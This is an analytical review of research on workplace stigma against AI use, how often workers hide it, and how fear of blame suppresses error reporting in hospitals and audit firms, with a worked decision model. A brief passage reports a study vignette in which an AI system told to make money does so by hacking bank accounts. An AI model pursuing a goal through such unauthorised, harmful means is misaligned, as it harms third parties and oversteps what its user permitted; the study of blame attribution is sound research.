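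David Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* reports a more direct test. In it, 93 freelancers who had labelled images with the help of AI recommendations returned to score other workers for a second round. They saw each worker's accuracy and how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer, and their pay depended on the second-round accuracy of the worker they ended up with. The scorers had used the same AI in the first round, and it had improved every worker's results. They still deducted about a third of a point for each extra percentage point of reliance on AI, while adding one point for each percentage point of accuracy. One could argue that a worker who does equally well with less help must be more skilled, but workers had the same help in the second round. Half an hour with an AI tool is also very different from years in an office where everyone has one. And listing reliance on AI next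 to accuracy may itself suggest that reliance should count.

A second possibility, and Atlassian's own interpretation, is that the penalty fades only where both the firm and its staff value AI. If so, promotion by the company isn't enough, and coworkers' attitudes would have to change too. The company Gai studied promoted its AI assistant for a year, yet employees who hadn't adopted it still penalised those who used AI.

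Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, tested the effect of such attitudes with a scenario very close to the analyst's. Participants in the UK imagined being new at a consulting firm and writing a market analysis. They read that their boss or colleagues usually asked either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help. They then learned which of the two they had asked, and that the client thought the report was poor. Participants regretted asking the AI more than asking the senior analyst, but the difference was smaller where asking AI was the norm. Whether the example came from the boss or from colleagues made no significant difference. Because the researchers assigned the workplace norm at random here, the norm itself must have changed how people felt. But they measured participants' regret about their own choices, not how others would have rated them, and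 reading a sentence about what colleagues usually do is a weak substitute for working among them.

Selection could also explain the pattern. People who accept AI may be more likely to join firms that value it, and those who dislike it may leave or never apply. Microsoft's engineers work for one of the biggest sellers of AI, so they aren't a random sample of programmers. Selection may also matter within Gai's company, where engineers chose whether to use the assistant. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told LeadDev that those who declined may have had sound reasons. They may have thought the tool wasn't very good, or worried about rare but serious mistakes. Someone with that opinion will both avoid AI and think less of people who rely on it, and making that person use it might change neither. Schilke and Reimann's results fit this explanation, since the loss of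 trust was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate.

Selection matters for the analyst because clients also use her work. If sceptics have merely gone elsewhere, some of them will be clients. Her manager may not mind that she used a chatbot, but the client relying on the false figure might.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

To separate these explanations, researchers would need a company where many teams do not yet use AI. They would randomly assign some teams to get an AI tool and enough training to use it every day, others to also get managers who use AI openly and praise others for doing so, and the rest to wait. Before the rollout and again a year later, every employee would rate identical work, some of it with a note disclosing AI use. The researchers would also track who left the company.

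| Reason the penalty fades | Teams with the tool alone | Teams with the tool and praise |
|---|---|---|
| People get used to AI | Penalty falls | Penalty falls about as far |
| The firm prizes AI | Penalty hardly changes | Penalty falls |
| Sceptics go elsewhere | Penalty hardly changes among those who stay | The same, though the team's average may fall as sceptics leave |

Random assignment would prevent people from choosing teams that suit their views, which none of the three main experiments could do. The company Gai studied would have been a good place to try this because more than half of its engineers had not yet opened the assistant. The explanations could also all be partly true. If so, the sizes of the changes would matter more than their direction.

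Coding tools also improved a great deal between Gai's 2024 figures on the use of the assistant and Butler's experiment in late 2025, so reviewers at Microsoft may have been kinder partly because the AI deserved more confidence. Ratings from the waiting teams in the proposed experiment would show how far opinion had shifted because of the technology alone.

### What engineers still hold against each other

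Even where people are no longer penalized for using AI, reviewers may treat work differently when AI is its author. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about code changes submitted by AI agents. When unsure about a change, respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval if it came from an agent than if it came from a person, though the survey did not observe actual reviews. They also wanted a clear statement of who was responsible. Butler's sentence described AI as an assistant to a human author. She and her colleagues wrote it before coding agents had a standard label, which many now add automatically, and they think reviewers might react differently to that label.

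Withholding approval is a sensible precaution. Butler's team did not ask participants whether they would approve the code, but they left about as many comments on code labelled as AI-assisted as on other code. If comments are a fair measure of checking, an author at Microsoft lost nothing by admitting AI use, but the admission also didn't make errors in the code easier to catch.

Attitudes to mistakes are a separate matter. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees, one of whom wrote that "if a mistake was made, blame should be assigned" and that what people do afterwards is the important part. Employees who preferred established ways of working cared slightly less than others about a group of qualities that included not blaming colleagues for honest mistakes. An analyst there might still hesitate to admit that the figure was wrong.

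## How many people hide their AI use, and why?

In surveys, the share of workers who hide their AI use ranges from about a fifth to nearly three-fifths. Most of this variation comes from differences in the questions. People who have hidden their use once and people who always hide it may both be counted, and the results also depend on whether the question is about telling a manager, a colleague or anyone at all.

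### Two surveys that seem to disagree

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues reported that 57% of employees had used AI at work in non-transparent ways. Their team at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with funding from the university and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG.

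The 57% combines two answers to the question "At your work, how often have you…", which were "Avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and "Presented AI-generated content as your own". People could answer never, rarely, sometimes, often or very often for each item. The researchers counted everyone who did not answer "never", which gave 61% for one item and 55% for the other. Without the people who answered "rarely", the shares fall to 42% and 39%. The 57% lies between 55% and 61%, so it looks like an average of the two items. It can't be the share of people who had done at least one of the two things, which must be 61% or more.

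The University of Melbourne's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, describes the 57% as employees who hide their AI use and present AI-generated work as their own. Many of them may have done only one of these things, and only once or twice, though the wording suggests a regular habit.

Gillespie and colleagues counted two other behaviors in the same way. Some 66% of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it, 42% of them at least sometimes, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI, 31% at least sometimes. The list had no item on whether people told anyone about those mistakes, and the totals don't show whether the employees who kept quiet about their AI use also made them.

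Atlassian's survey of 1,006 US knowledge workers in late April and early May 2026 seems to show the opposite. Its article describes nearly 80% as "entirely transparent with their managers and peers", but elsewhere gives the share as roughly three in four. Atlassian did not publish the question with the results.

Both surveys could be right about the same people. Suppose the analyst always tells the colleague at the next desk when she has used a chatbot, and usually tells her manager, but didn't tell him she used one for the market report. She has avoided revealing her AI use at least once, so she belongs to the 57%. But she could truthfully tell a pollster that she is generally very open about using AI.

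Other surveys fall between these two. Tech.co's *Gen Z Most Likely to Sneakily Use AI Without Telling the Boss* reports a survey by the payroll company Gusto, in which 45% of 1,000 US employees had used AI at work without telling their manager. *The AI Workplace Audit* (Kurtuy, 2026) describes a survey by the CV-writing company Novorésumé, in which 86% of 1,000 full-time US workers used AI for work. According to Shadow AI Watch, 23% of the AI users in that survey said that their manager had no idea or that they were actively hiding it, and another 30% said they were selective about when and to whom they mentioned it.

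| Survey | What counts as hiding | Share | Does the analyst count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG, 47 countries, 2024–25 | Ever avoided revealing AI use, or ever presented its output as one's own | 57% | Yes |
| Gusto, US | Ever used AI without telling one's manager | 45% | Yes |
| Novorésumé, US, early 2026 | Manager doesn't know, or worker is actively hiding it | 23% | No, she is among the 30% who are selective |
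| Atlassian, US, spring 2026 | Not open with managers and peers | 20–25% | Probably not |

Novorésumé found that 47% of workers were fully open about their AI use, while Atlassian found that nearly 80% were open, although both surveyed the same country at about the same time. Another 30% of Novorésumé's respondents were selective about disclosing their use, and such people probably describe themselves as open when asked a general question. Counting them as open brings Novorésumé's total to 77%, close to Atlassian's figure. Atlassian also surveyed only knowledge workers, who may have less reason to hide AI use than other employees.

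Selective disclosure matters for oversight because the people who aren't told may be the ones who most need to know. In HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’*, a third of more than 1,500 British workers did not tell bosses or senior colleagues that they used AI, and only 13% discussed it openly with senior staff. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), an interview study of 19 computing students, eight were comfortable telling close friends or other open AI users, but most of the 19, including some of those eight, hid their use from classmates and instructors. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, a small survey by Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), some respondents would tell colleagues about AI but not clients. An analyst who did this would count as open by Atlassian's standard, but the client would not know where the €4 billion came from.

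Country and date could explain part of the gap between the Atlassian and Melbourne figures, but it's hard to say how much. The two are more than a year apart, and the Melbourne sample included many countries where AI use at work is much more common than in the US. None of these organisations asked similar workers the same question at both dates, so we can't tell from these figures whether people hide their AI use less than they used to.

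KPMG, like Atlassian, has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on managing AI. The Melbourne researchers ran their study independently. The choice between asking "have you ever" and "do you usually" can be enough to make a survey's results suit its sponsor, without anyone inventing data.

### Hiding AI use from pollsters

All of these surveys depend on people admitting to a stranger what they may not admit at work. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas tested whether students admit their AI use in surveys. They asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use and then about their peers' use. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said that they used AI, but 90% thought that the average student did. Both answers estimate how common AI use is among students, so they should match on average.

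The researchers think most of the gap comes from students hiding their own use, and in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas puts the true figure at about 90%. This seems too confident. Part of the evidence is a second survey, in which 98 undergraduates explained the gap mainly by shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work, but they were guessing about other people's motives. Students may also overestimate how many of their peers use AI, as they tend to overestimate how much their peers drink, because a few people with ChatGPT open in a lecture can make it look as if everybody uses it. The true figure could be anywhere between 60% and 90%.

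If workers do the same, surveys of concealment miss some of the people who hide AI most carefully, because anyone who denies using it is never asked about hiding it. In an invented example, 80 of 100 workers use AI, but 20 of them deny it both at work and to the pollster. The other 60 admit it to the pollster, and 15 of them say they hide it at work. The survey would find that 25% of AI users hide it, while the true share would be 35 of 80, or 44%.

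Imas points out that employees may also exaggerate their AI use if their bosses want them to use it. Some of the workers who told Atlassian they were open about AI may therefore rarely use it. Asking workers about their colleagues as well as themselves would at least show whether they tend to overstate or understate their own use.

### Worrying about stigma without hiding

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) published results from 1,250 interviews about AI that its chatbot, Claude, conducted with working people. Of the 1,000 in the general workforce sample, 69% mentioned the social stigma that can come with using AI at work. People can mention stigma without hiding their use, so this figure doesn't show how many hid it. One fact-checker, aware of how many people dislike AI, told nobody about using it. A salesperson who had heard colleagues call people "too lazy" for sending AI-written emails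 did not describe hiding anything.

Anthropic recruited these people through websites that pay for small online tasks, and an AI tool sorted their answers into themes, so the 69% is a rough estimate of how many people know about the stigma.

*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed the same interviews for signs that AI was obscuring what a worker had done. By its count, about 31% of interviewees described using AI in a way that concealed how much work they had put in, including people who merely let this happen. Many didn't seem troubled by it, but they were more careful about content they might have to defend. Among the scientists, those who guarded against material they could not vouch for outnumbered those who did not by nine to one. One scientist checked every reference because about half the time the AI supplied quotations that did not exist. So a worker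 can hide the effort AI saved and still check its output carefully.

### Why people keep quiet

It is harder to measure why people hide their AI use than how many do, partly because some pollsters include a reason in the question. Lichtenberg (2025) reports that 48.8% of more than 1,000 US workers told the software company WalkMe that they hid AI use to avoid judgement. But in a survey by the software company Slingshot, described in BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*, only 45% of employees kept their AI use quiet for any reason.

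Among Slingshot's respondents, those aged 18 to 28 kept quiet about using AI because they feared judgement (47%) or thought it would look like cutting corners (44%), while older workers most often said they saw no need to mention it. Staying silent for that last reason is hardly concealment, and a kinder culture would not change it, but a direct question might. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked 300 people to imagine having used a chatbot for various purposes. For tasks such as office work, school work and creative writing, 72% would not have mentioned it unprompted, but only 54% would have hidden it from someone who asked. A manager who asks where a figure came from could therefore learn about AI use that people would not have volunteered.

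A kinder culture has the best chance of changing people's fear of looking lazy or unskilled, since that fear depends on what colleagues actually think. The same fear can also lead people to avoid AI altogether. Lin (2026), in *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills*, reports a November 2026 survey of more than 1,800 US white-collar workers by the workplace research firm Seramount. Only 58% of workers under 30 used AI at work, compared with 67% of Generation X (roughly ages 45 to 60), and Lin links the younger workers' reluctance to fear of stigma. Some of the younger workers may also have used AI without telling Seramount.

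However, many people disapprove of their own AI use. When Zhang and colleagues sorted 77 real cases of secret use by motive, the most common was the user's moral doubt, such as a feeling of cheating, with 26 cases. Only eight involved a fear that others would criticise the user's abilities. Most of the cases were unrelated to work, and attitudes have probably changed since early 2024. Still, hearing that nobody minds may not reassure people who have moral doubts themselves. It might help more if a manager said which uses he considers legitimate and why.

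A kinder culture would do little for people who use forbidden tools, because they risk dismissal. Gloucestershire Police dismissed a staff member who used AI against the force's rules and got around its blocks with personal accounts. Deloitte's figure of nearly one in ten UK workers, from a survey of 25,000, may understate unauthorised use, which a Microsoft report put at 71%, according to Claims Journal. Bans may not stop the behaviour. Gillespie and colleagues found that practices such as uploading company information to public AI tools were most common where employers had banned generative AI (67%) and least common where there was no policy (33%). Employers may have imposed bans because staff were already doing this, so the figures don't show that bans make matters worse. An employer who wants these people to speak up has to offer an approved tool or promise not to punish those who come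 forward.

Unclear rules are easier to fix. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise* reports that 60% of 2,900 full-time UK workers surveyed in 2026 said their employer had no AI guidelines or that they weren't sure whether it had any. Someone who doesn't know whether chatbots are allowed has good reason to keep quiet about using one. A page of written guidance can settle that question in a way that friendly colleagues can't.

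Fear of replacement is harder to address, because a culture that celebrates AI could make it worse. In Deloitte's survey, 63% of workers worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. In a Cox Business survey reported by NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society, nearly half of younger employees hesitated to share how much of their work involved AI, largely for this reason. If the analyst's manager praises her for finishing a four-day report in one day, she may worry that he will need fewer analysts next year. Reassurance would help only if it came from whoever decides on jobs and she believed it.

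Finally, some people benefit from hiding their AI use. DESIblitz reports a 2025 survey by the software company Ivanti in which 38% of UK employees who used AI at work enjoyed the edge it gave them. Shadow AI Watch describes Novorésumé's respondents as keeping the time that AI saves for themselves. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) found that knowledge workers saw removing obvious signs of AI as a valuable skill, partly because it helped them avoid stigma and partly because it confirmed their own expertise. Employers could weaken these motives by letting people keep some of the time they save or by giving them credit for good prompting and checking, but a friendlier attitude toward AI would not weaken them on its own.

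One lecturer who answered Wei and colleagues' survey had a reason that fits none of these. The lecturer did not want to tell colleagues about a failed experiment with AI because those colleagues were too fond of AI to listen to any criticism of it.

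## What does blame do to error reporting?

Blame can make a badly run workplace look safer than a well-run one. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies how teams learn, joined a study of drug errors in hospitals. She expected wards with better managers and working relationships to make fewer mistakes, but those wards had more mistakes on record.

### Better-run wards, more recorded errors

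For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors on eight wards in two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the wards informally and collecting confidential written reports. Edmondson separately surveyed nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their wards, and 159 of the 289 replied. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, an online summary of her 1996 paper, the investigators found 2.3 errors per thousand patient days on one ward and 23.7 on another. Wards where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have more errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that both measures ranked the wards identically.

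Edmondson's explanation was that the recorded error rate depends on both how many mistakes staff make and how willing they are to report them. Her data offered several ways to check this. The number of errors that investigators knew of only because someone on the ward had volunteered them correlated strongly with the manager's rating (0.79). For errors that the investigators also found in the charts, the correlation was only 0.31. If good managers caused more mistakes, the extra ones should have turned up in the charts too.

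Another check used harm that nobody could have prevented, such as a reaction to a drug in a patient with no known allergy. Such harm was unrelated to how staff rated their ward, so the well-led wards probably weren't just using riskier drugs. When Edmondson adjusted for how ill the patients were, the relationship became slightly stronger.

A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey answers nor the error counts, observed the eight wards and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error counts, except for one clear outlier. The manager of the most open ward considered a "nonpunitive environment" essential. On the most authoritarian ward, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

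With only eight wards, though, chance alone could produce a gap as wide as the one between 0.79 and 0.31. The survey question closest to blame asked whether people on the ward held mistakes against each other. Wards where they didn't had more recorded errors, but this correlation was only 0.44, too weak to rule out chance. Edmondson therefore had better evidence for a link between good managers and more recorded errors than for fear of blame as its cause. She suspected that open wards also made fewer mistakes, but she couldn't count the mistakes nobody detected.

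Because blame can discourage staff from reporting errors, a manager can't treat the number of reports as the number of errors. Suppose staff on one ward make 20 errors a month and report 16 of them, while staff on another make 40 and report 4. The second ward looks four times safer from its reports, although its staff make twice as many errors. A new manager takes over the second ward, and a year later its staff make 30 errors a month and report 15. The ward has become safer, but its reports have nearly quadrupled. The hospital's director would need another source, such as a review of patients' charts, to know whether staff were making more errors or reporting more of them.

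### Teams that talk about mistakes

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) introduced psychological safety, a term the 1996 paper did not use, as a property of teams and tested it outside hospitals. Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 sales, production, management and design teams at an office furniture company with about 5,000 employees. She measured psychological safety by asking how far they agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". She also asked about *learning behaviour*, which includes seeking feedback, asking for help, experimenting and talking about errors. Managers outside each team who received its work rated the team separately.

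The safer a team's members felt, the more learning behaviour they reported, with a correlation of 0.80. Part of this could come from cheerful people answering every question positively, but the correlation was still 0.60 when the outside managers rated the learning. The managers also rated the work of teams that learned more as better. Once Edmondson took learning into account, psychological safety no longer predicted performance, which suggests that it helps teams mainly by getting them to learn.

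She also thought that to own up to an error, people need confidence that their team can do something useful with the information. The evidence was mixed. A team's confidence in its own abilities helped predict learning beyond what psychological safety predicted when outsiders rated the learning, but not when members rated their own.

Edmondson surveyed one company at one time, so teams may have come to feel safe because they learned well. She also did not count error reports. Her study covers a wider range of jobs than the hospital research and adds a plausible explanation of why silence harms the team as well as the patient.

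### When is it worth reporting a mistake?

Suppose a nurse realises at the end of her shift that she gave a patient the wrong dose. The patient seems fine, and nobody else has noticed. Reporting the error brings her a benefit B, because the ward can learn from it and her conscience is clear, but it also takes effort E and brings blame C. If she keeps quiet, she loses nothing unless somebody later finds the error, which has probability q. She then faces a penalty F for both making the mistake and hiding it.

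Reporting leaves her with B − E − C, and silence leaves her with −qF on average. Reporting is therefore the better choice when

qF > C + E − B.

With illustrative values of B = 1, E = 1, C = 4 and F = 10, the right-hand side is 4, so she reports only if she thinks the chance of discovery is above 0.4. Nobody has measured these values. The table changes one of them at a time.

| What changes | She reports if q is above |
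|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 |
| Her manager blames people half as much (C = 2) | 0.2 |
| The form takes three times the effort (E = 3) | 0.6 |
| Nobody acts on reports and she feels no better for filing one (B = 0) | 0.5 |
| The hospital punishes hidden errors twice as hard (F = 20) | 0.2 |

If the hospital doubles both C and F, the threshold stays at 0.4. In this example, managers' overall harshness matters less than how differently they treat people who own up and people they catch. If a mild manager sets both C and F at 2, only a nurse who was certain of being caught would report.

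The rule also predicts that reports of near misses will disappear first. A nurse who notices the wrong dose before giving it leaves almost nothing for anyone to discover, so q is close to zero and F hardly matters. She will report it only if B is greater than C and E together, and even slight blame can be enough to stop her.

Nurses don't do this calculation. Edmondson describes team members' beliefs about what happens to people who speak up as mostly tacit and taken for granted. Part of C is also internal. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she says that errors bring up shame, and that the pressure to look good in front of a group magnifies it. A kinder manager can relieve that pressure, but perhaps not all of the shame.

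### What hospital staff fear

Many nurses fear what will happen to them if they report an error. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) reviewed 16 studies from 2019 to 2024 covering about 3,800 hospital nurses. Eight of the studies came from Iran, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The nurses feared discipline, demotion, fines, lawsuits, and losing their jobs or their colleagues' respect. In one study, 68% said their hospital had a blame culture.

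The fear may exceed the actual blame. In one of the studies, 53% of nurses thought reporting an error could embarrass a coworker, but only about a quarter said colleagues blamed people who made errors.

Nurses' intentions are a poor guide to what they do. In one of the reviewed studies, 84% said that they would not hide an error out of self-interest. In another, 89 of the 123 nurses who had experienced an adverse event had not reported it. Nurses often left out near misses and saw them as part of the job, which fits the decision rule. But some did not consider near misses errors at all, and they would have kept quiet even without fear.

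*Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses* asked roughly 400 nurses in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, about a fear much like the one AI users describe. Of these nurses, 52% would rather not report a medication error than look incompetent in front of their coworkers, while 46% disagreed. The split could come from differences between wards, because Edmondson found that nurses in the same hospital could have opposite expectations about reporting errors. One was "never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while another spoke of being put on trial.

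*Patient safety culture assessment in five public hospitals of Sichuan Province* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that 53% of 468 Chinese hospital staff were positive about the reporting of safety events, compared with 76% of American staff. Only 52% of the Chinese staff were positive about how their hospital responded to errors. Blame may have discouraged reporting, but just as few were positive about staffing and the pace of work, so they may have been too busy to report.

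### Too busy, too complicated, no reply

*How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) found in 19 studies of the English National Health Service (NHS) that blame was one of several barriers to reporting, along with lack of time, awkward forms and lack of feedback. At one mental health trust, staff in focus groups named time as the biggest barrier and resented typing in information that other hospital systems already held. In a survey of 581 clinicians at 11 trusts, many attributed poor reporting to fear of repercussions, but there were also complaints that the form was too complex and that reports served to meet targets.

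Time and awkward forms raise E in the decision rule, while a lack of feedback lowers B. In another survey in the review, covering 267 staff at five hospitals, only 28% of those who had filed a report received any feedback, and 60% saw similar incidents happen again. After that experience, people can decide that the next report isn't worth the trouble even if they fear no one. Blame may also have eased in some places. Staff at three ambulance trusts remembered a culture of fear but said they now mostly felt able to report.

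In *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues (2025) heard a similar mixture of problems from 110 people, most of them Australian health staff involved in reviewing incidents. Respondents said blame and resistance to reporting persisted in some hospitals. They also described heavy workloads and lessons that did not spread beyond the reviews, and only 58% thought organisations consistently accepted reviewers' recommendations.

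Sometimes staff don't realise that there is anything to report. The inspector general of the US health department asked hospitals whether their own systems had recorded patient harm that it had identified in an earlier investigation. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of the 266 events were missing from the hospitals' systems. In 46% of the missing cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, and in another 18% the hospital did not normally record events of that kind.

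This evidence is valuable because the inspectors' list of events did not depend on anyone reporting them. However, many of the events were known complications and side effects, according to TechTarget, and a nurse has less reason to fear blame for a side effect than for a wrong dose. The explanations also came from the hospitals, and it is more comfortable to tell an inspector that an event didn't count as harm than that staff were afraid to mention it.

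Individual nurses may adjust their answers in the same way, since being busy is easier to admit than being scared. A nurse may also have more than one reason for staying silent. With the numbers used earlier, a nurse who puts the chance of discovery at 35% stays silent, but she would report the error if C fell from 4 to 3 or if E fell from 1 to 0. Fear and paperwork are therefore both reasons for her silence.

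A trial on 20 nursing units at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles compares a redesigned reporting system with the existing one, which is roughly a way to test how much the paperwork matters without changing the managers. MedPath's *Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* lists the rate at which nurses report serious medication incidents among its outcomes, along with their views of the feedback they get.

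### Training head nurses not to blame

In *From blame to learning*, Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tried to improve reporting by training 70 head nurses at a Cairo hospital in *just culture*, a policy with roots in aviation of not punishing honest mistakes while still acting on recklessness. In eight sessions over a month, the head nurses practised giving feedback without blame, filled in mock incident reports and looked for the causes of errors. The researchers also questioned 400 staff nurses, who did not take the course, before and after it.

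| Measure | Range of scale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head nurses' knowledge of just culture | 0–100 | 61.0 | 88.5 |
| Head nurses' view of how fairly and openly the hospital handles errors | 27–189 | 72.7 | 111.2 |
| Staff nurses' silence about problems | 9–45 | 31.8 | 19.7 |
| The part of that silence due to fear | 3–15 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| How often staff nurses say they report errors | 1 (never) to 3 (always) | 1.45 | 2.30 |

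These are very large improvements, especially for nurses who had not attended the sessions. But Badran and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't show that the course caused them. The hospital was already working towards national accreditation standards on patient safety, which alone could have changed attitudes. The nurses also rated their own reporting, and they may have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. Nobody checked whether the number of incident reports rose.

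The published figures also contain mistakes. The total score for error reporting after the course is 17.60, but its five parts add up to 16.60. A table that sorts the head nurses by level of knowledge includes only 50 of the 70. Neither mistake would reverse the result, but both are reasons not to rely on its exact size.

Even if reporting did rise, less blame may not be the cause. The course also covered how reporting works and how to use reports to improve care, so it could have lowered E and raised B as well as lowering C. Silence due to poor communication also fell, from 10.3 to 6.6.

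An earlier Belgian study followed 54 nursing teams in four hospitals for six months. Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk* reports that the researchers first asked whether head nurses acted on what they told staff about safety, and later examined error reporting. Because they asked about the head nurses first, it is less likely that the reporting shaped opinions of them. But the head nurses weren't randomly assigned to teams, so good ones may have worked with teams that were already open.

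### Testing blame separately

None of these hospital studies isolates the effect of fear of blame. Smit and Peddle warn that nurses may have given answers that made them look good in the 13 quantitative studies they reviewed, all of which were surveys. Of the 19 studies that Louch and colleagues reviewed, 11 used interviews, focus groups or questionnaires, and six used incident records, which omit unreported incidents.

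The closest thing to a direct test involved auditors, the accountants who check companies' books. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, gave more than 190 auditors a scenario in which they found an error in files that a reviewer had already passed. The error suggested that the client's accounts were seriously wrong. The researchers varied whether the auditor's office was open about mistakes or blamed people for them, whether the auditor or a colleague had made the error, and whether it was a mechanical slip, such as a wrong sum, or an error of judgement.

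Auditors were less willing to report an error when the scenario described an office that blamed people for mistakes. The researchers set the office's attitude themselves, so it must have caused the difference in what auditors said they would do. But people in the open office also learned from mistakes, so the experiment changed the usefulness of reporting as well as the blame. The effect appeared only for mechanical slips and only for colleagues' errors. Auditors were not detectably less willing to report their own errors in the blaming office.

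This last result doesn't fit well with the idea that blame stops people from reporting their own mistakes. One explanation follows from the decision rule. If an auditor's own error is discovered, everyone knows who made it, so F is high and she has good reason to admit it in either office. If the error was a colleague's, nobody can easily prove that she noticed it, so F is low and the blame she expects has more influence on her decision.

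Auditors may also have been reluctant to tell researchers that they would hide their own mistakes. When people in professional services instead predicted what colleagues would do about their own errors, they expected less reporting in a blaming workplace. *Walking the Talk?*, an interview study by Gold, Detzen and colleagues, found that auditors spoke of learning from errors but became defensive in practice because they feared repercussions.

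As on Edmondson's wards, much depends on the immediate workplace. *For Auditors, the Blame Game is the Losing Game*, from Queen's School of Business, attributes the treatment of mistakes largely to the culture of the local office rather than the norms of the whole firm. A firm can therefore say it welcomes error reports while an auditor in one of its offices has seen her manager punish someone for filing one.

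## Are AI errors less likely to be reported than other errors?

There is a good argument that AI errors are less likely to be reported, but hardly any direct evidence. A nurse who reports a wrong dose admits that she made a mistake. An analyst who honestly reports that the €4 billion figure is false also has to admit that she got it from a chatbot. If her manager thinks less of her for using AI as well as for the mistake, she has more reason than the nurse to keep quiet.

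### Two admissions at once

With the illustrative values used earlier for blame (C = 4), effort (E = 1), benefit (B = 1) and the penalty for a hidden mistake (F = 10), an employee reports a mistake if she puts the chance of discovery, q, above 0.4. Suppose that admitting AI use costs her a further D = 2. She now reports only if

q > (C + D + E − B) / F = (4 + 2 + 1 − 1) / 10 = 0.6.

If the analyst thinks the client has an even chance of noticing a false figure, she will admit the error if the figure came from an old industry handbook but not if it came from a chatbot.

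Nobody has measured D for someone reporting an error, but one experiment gives a rough idea of its size. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, freelancers rating other workers marked them down about a third as much for an extra use of AI as for a wrong answer. If the analyst were penalized in the same proportion for admitting AI use and admitting an error, D would be about 1.3 and her threshold about 0.53. This estimate is very rough, because the raters saw overall percentages and none of the workers had admitted anything.

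The penalties for admitting an error and for admitting AI use may not simply add up. The freelancers in that experiment worried that relying on AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. Using a chatbot and then missing its mistake seems to confirm this, so the penalty for admitting both could be larger than the two separate penalties combined. It could also be smaller, because a manager who has just learned that a figure in a client's report is false already thinks the analyst was careless, and the chatbot may only explain how the error happened.

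Keeping quiet also becomes riskier if whoever finds the error would discover the chatbot use too, because having AI use exposed reduces trust more than disclosing it does. If exposure adds 3 to F, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 6/13, or about 0.46, and most of the extra deterrent to reporting disappears.

The analyst can also report the false figure without mentioning the chatbot. She then faces C but not D, so her threshold is 0.4 again, unless she expects awkward questions about her source. If most people do this, a disclosure penalty will hardly change the number of error reports, but few of them will mention AI.

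There are also reasons to expect AI errors to be easier to report than others. Her manager might blame the chatbot for part of the mistake, which would lower C. Where nearly everyone uses AI, as among the Microsoft engineers, D may be close to zero.

| Situation | She reports if q is above |
|---|---|
| The figure came from a handbook | 0.4 |
| It came from a chatbot, and admitting this costs her 2 | 0.6 |
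| The same, but discovery would also expose the chatbot (F = 13) | 0.46 |
| Admitting AI use costs 2, but her manager puts half the blame on the chatbot (C = 2) | 0.4 |
| Nobody minds AI use (D = 0) | 0.4 |
| Nobody minds AI use, and her manager puts half the blame on the chatbot | 0.2 |

The answer therefore depends largely on whether the chatbot takes more blame off her than she incurs by having used it.

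### Can she blame the chatbot?

People do blame AI systems, at least when the systems act on their own. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they gave the AI a blame rating of 78 and the user 45. But this user had asked for something harmless and had no part in choosing the method. The analyst, by contrast, read the figure before she pasted it, so she could have stopped the error.

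People also find fault with users. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who read about AI systems behaving badly often criticised the person for not understanding the system's limits or not switching to another one. Those who knew more about AI frequently blamed poor prompting. This suggests that admitting an AI error could still bring extra blame even if everyone used AI. Experienced colleagues may not mind that the analyst used a chatbot, but they may think she should have known that chatbots invent figures.

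A manager can't discipline a chatbot, so any blame he puts on it must either disappear or go to somebody else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested where it goes in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for incidents involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or lost business data. The jurors could blame the victim, the company that provided the AI, the user or the AI itself, and 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

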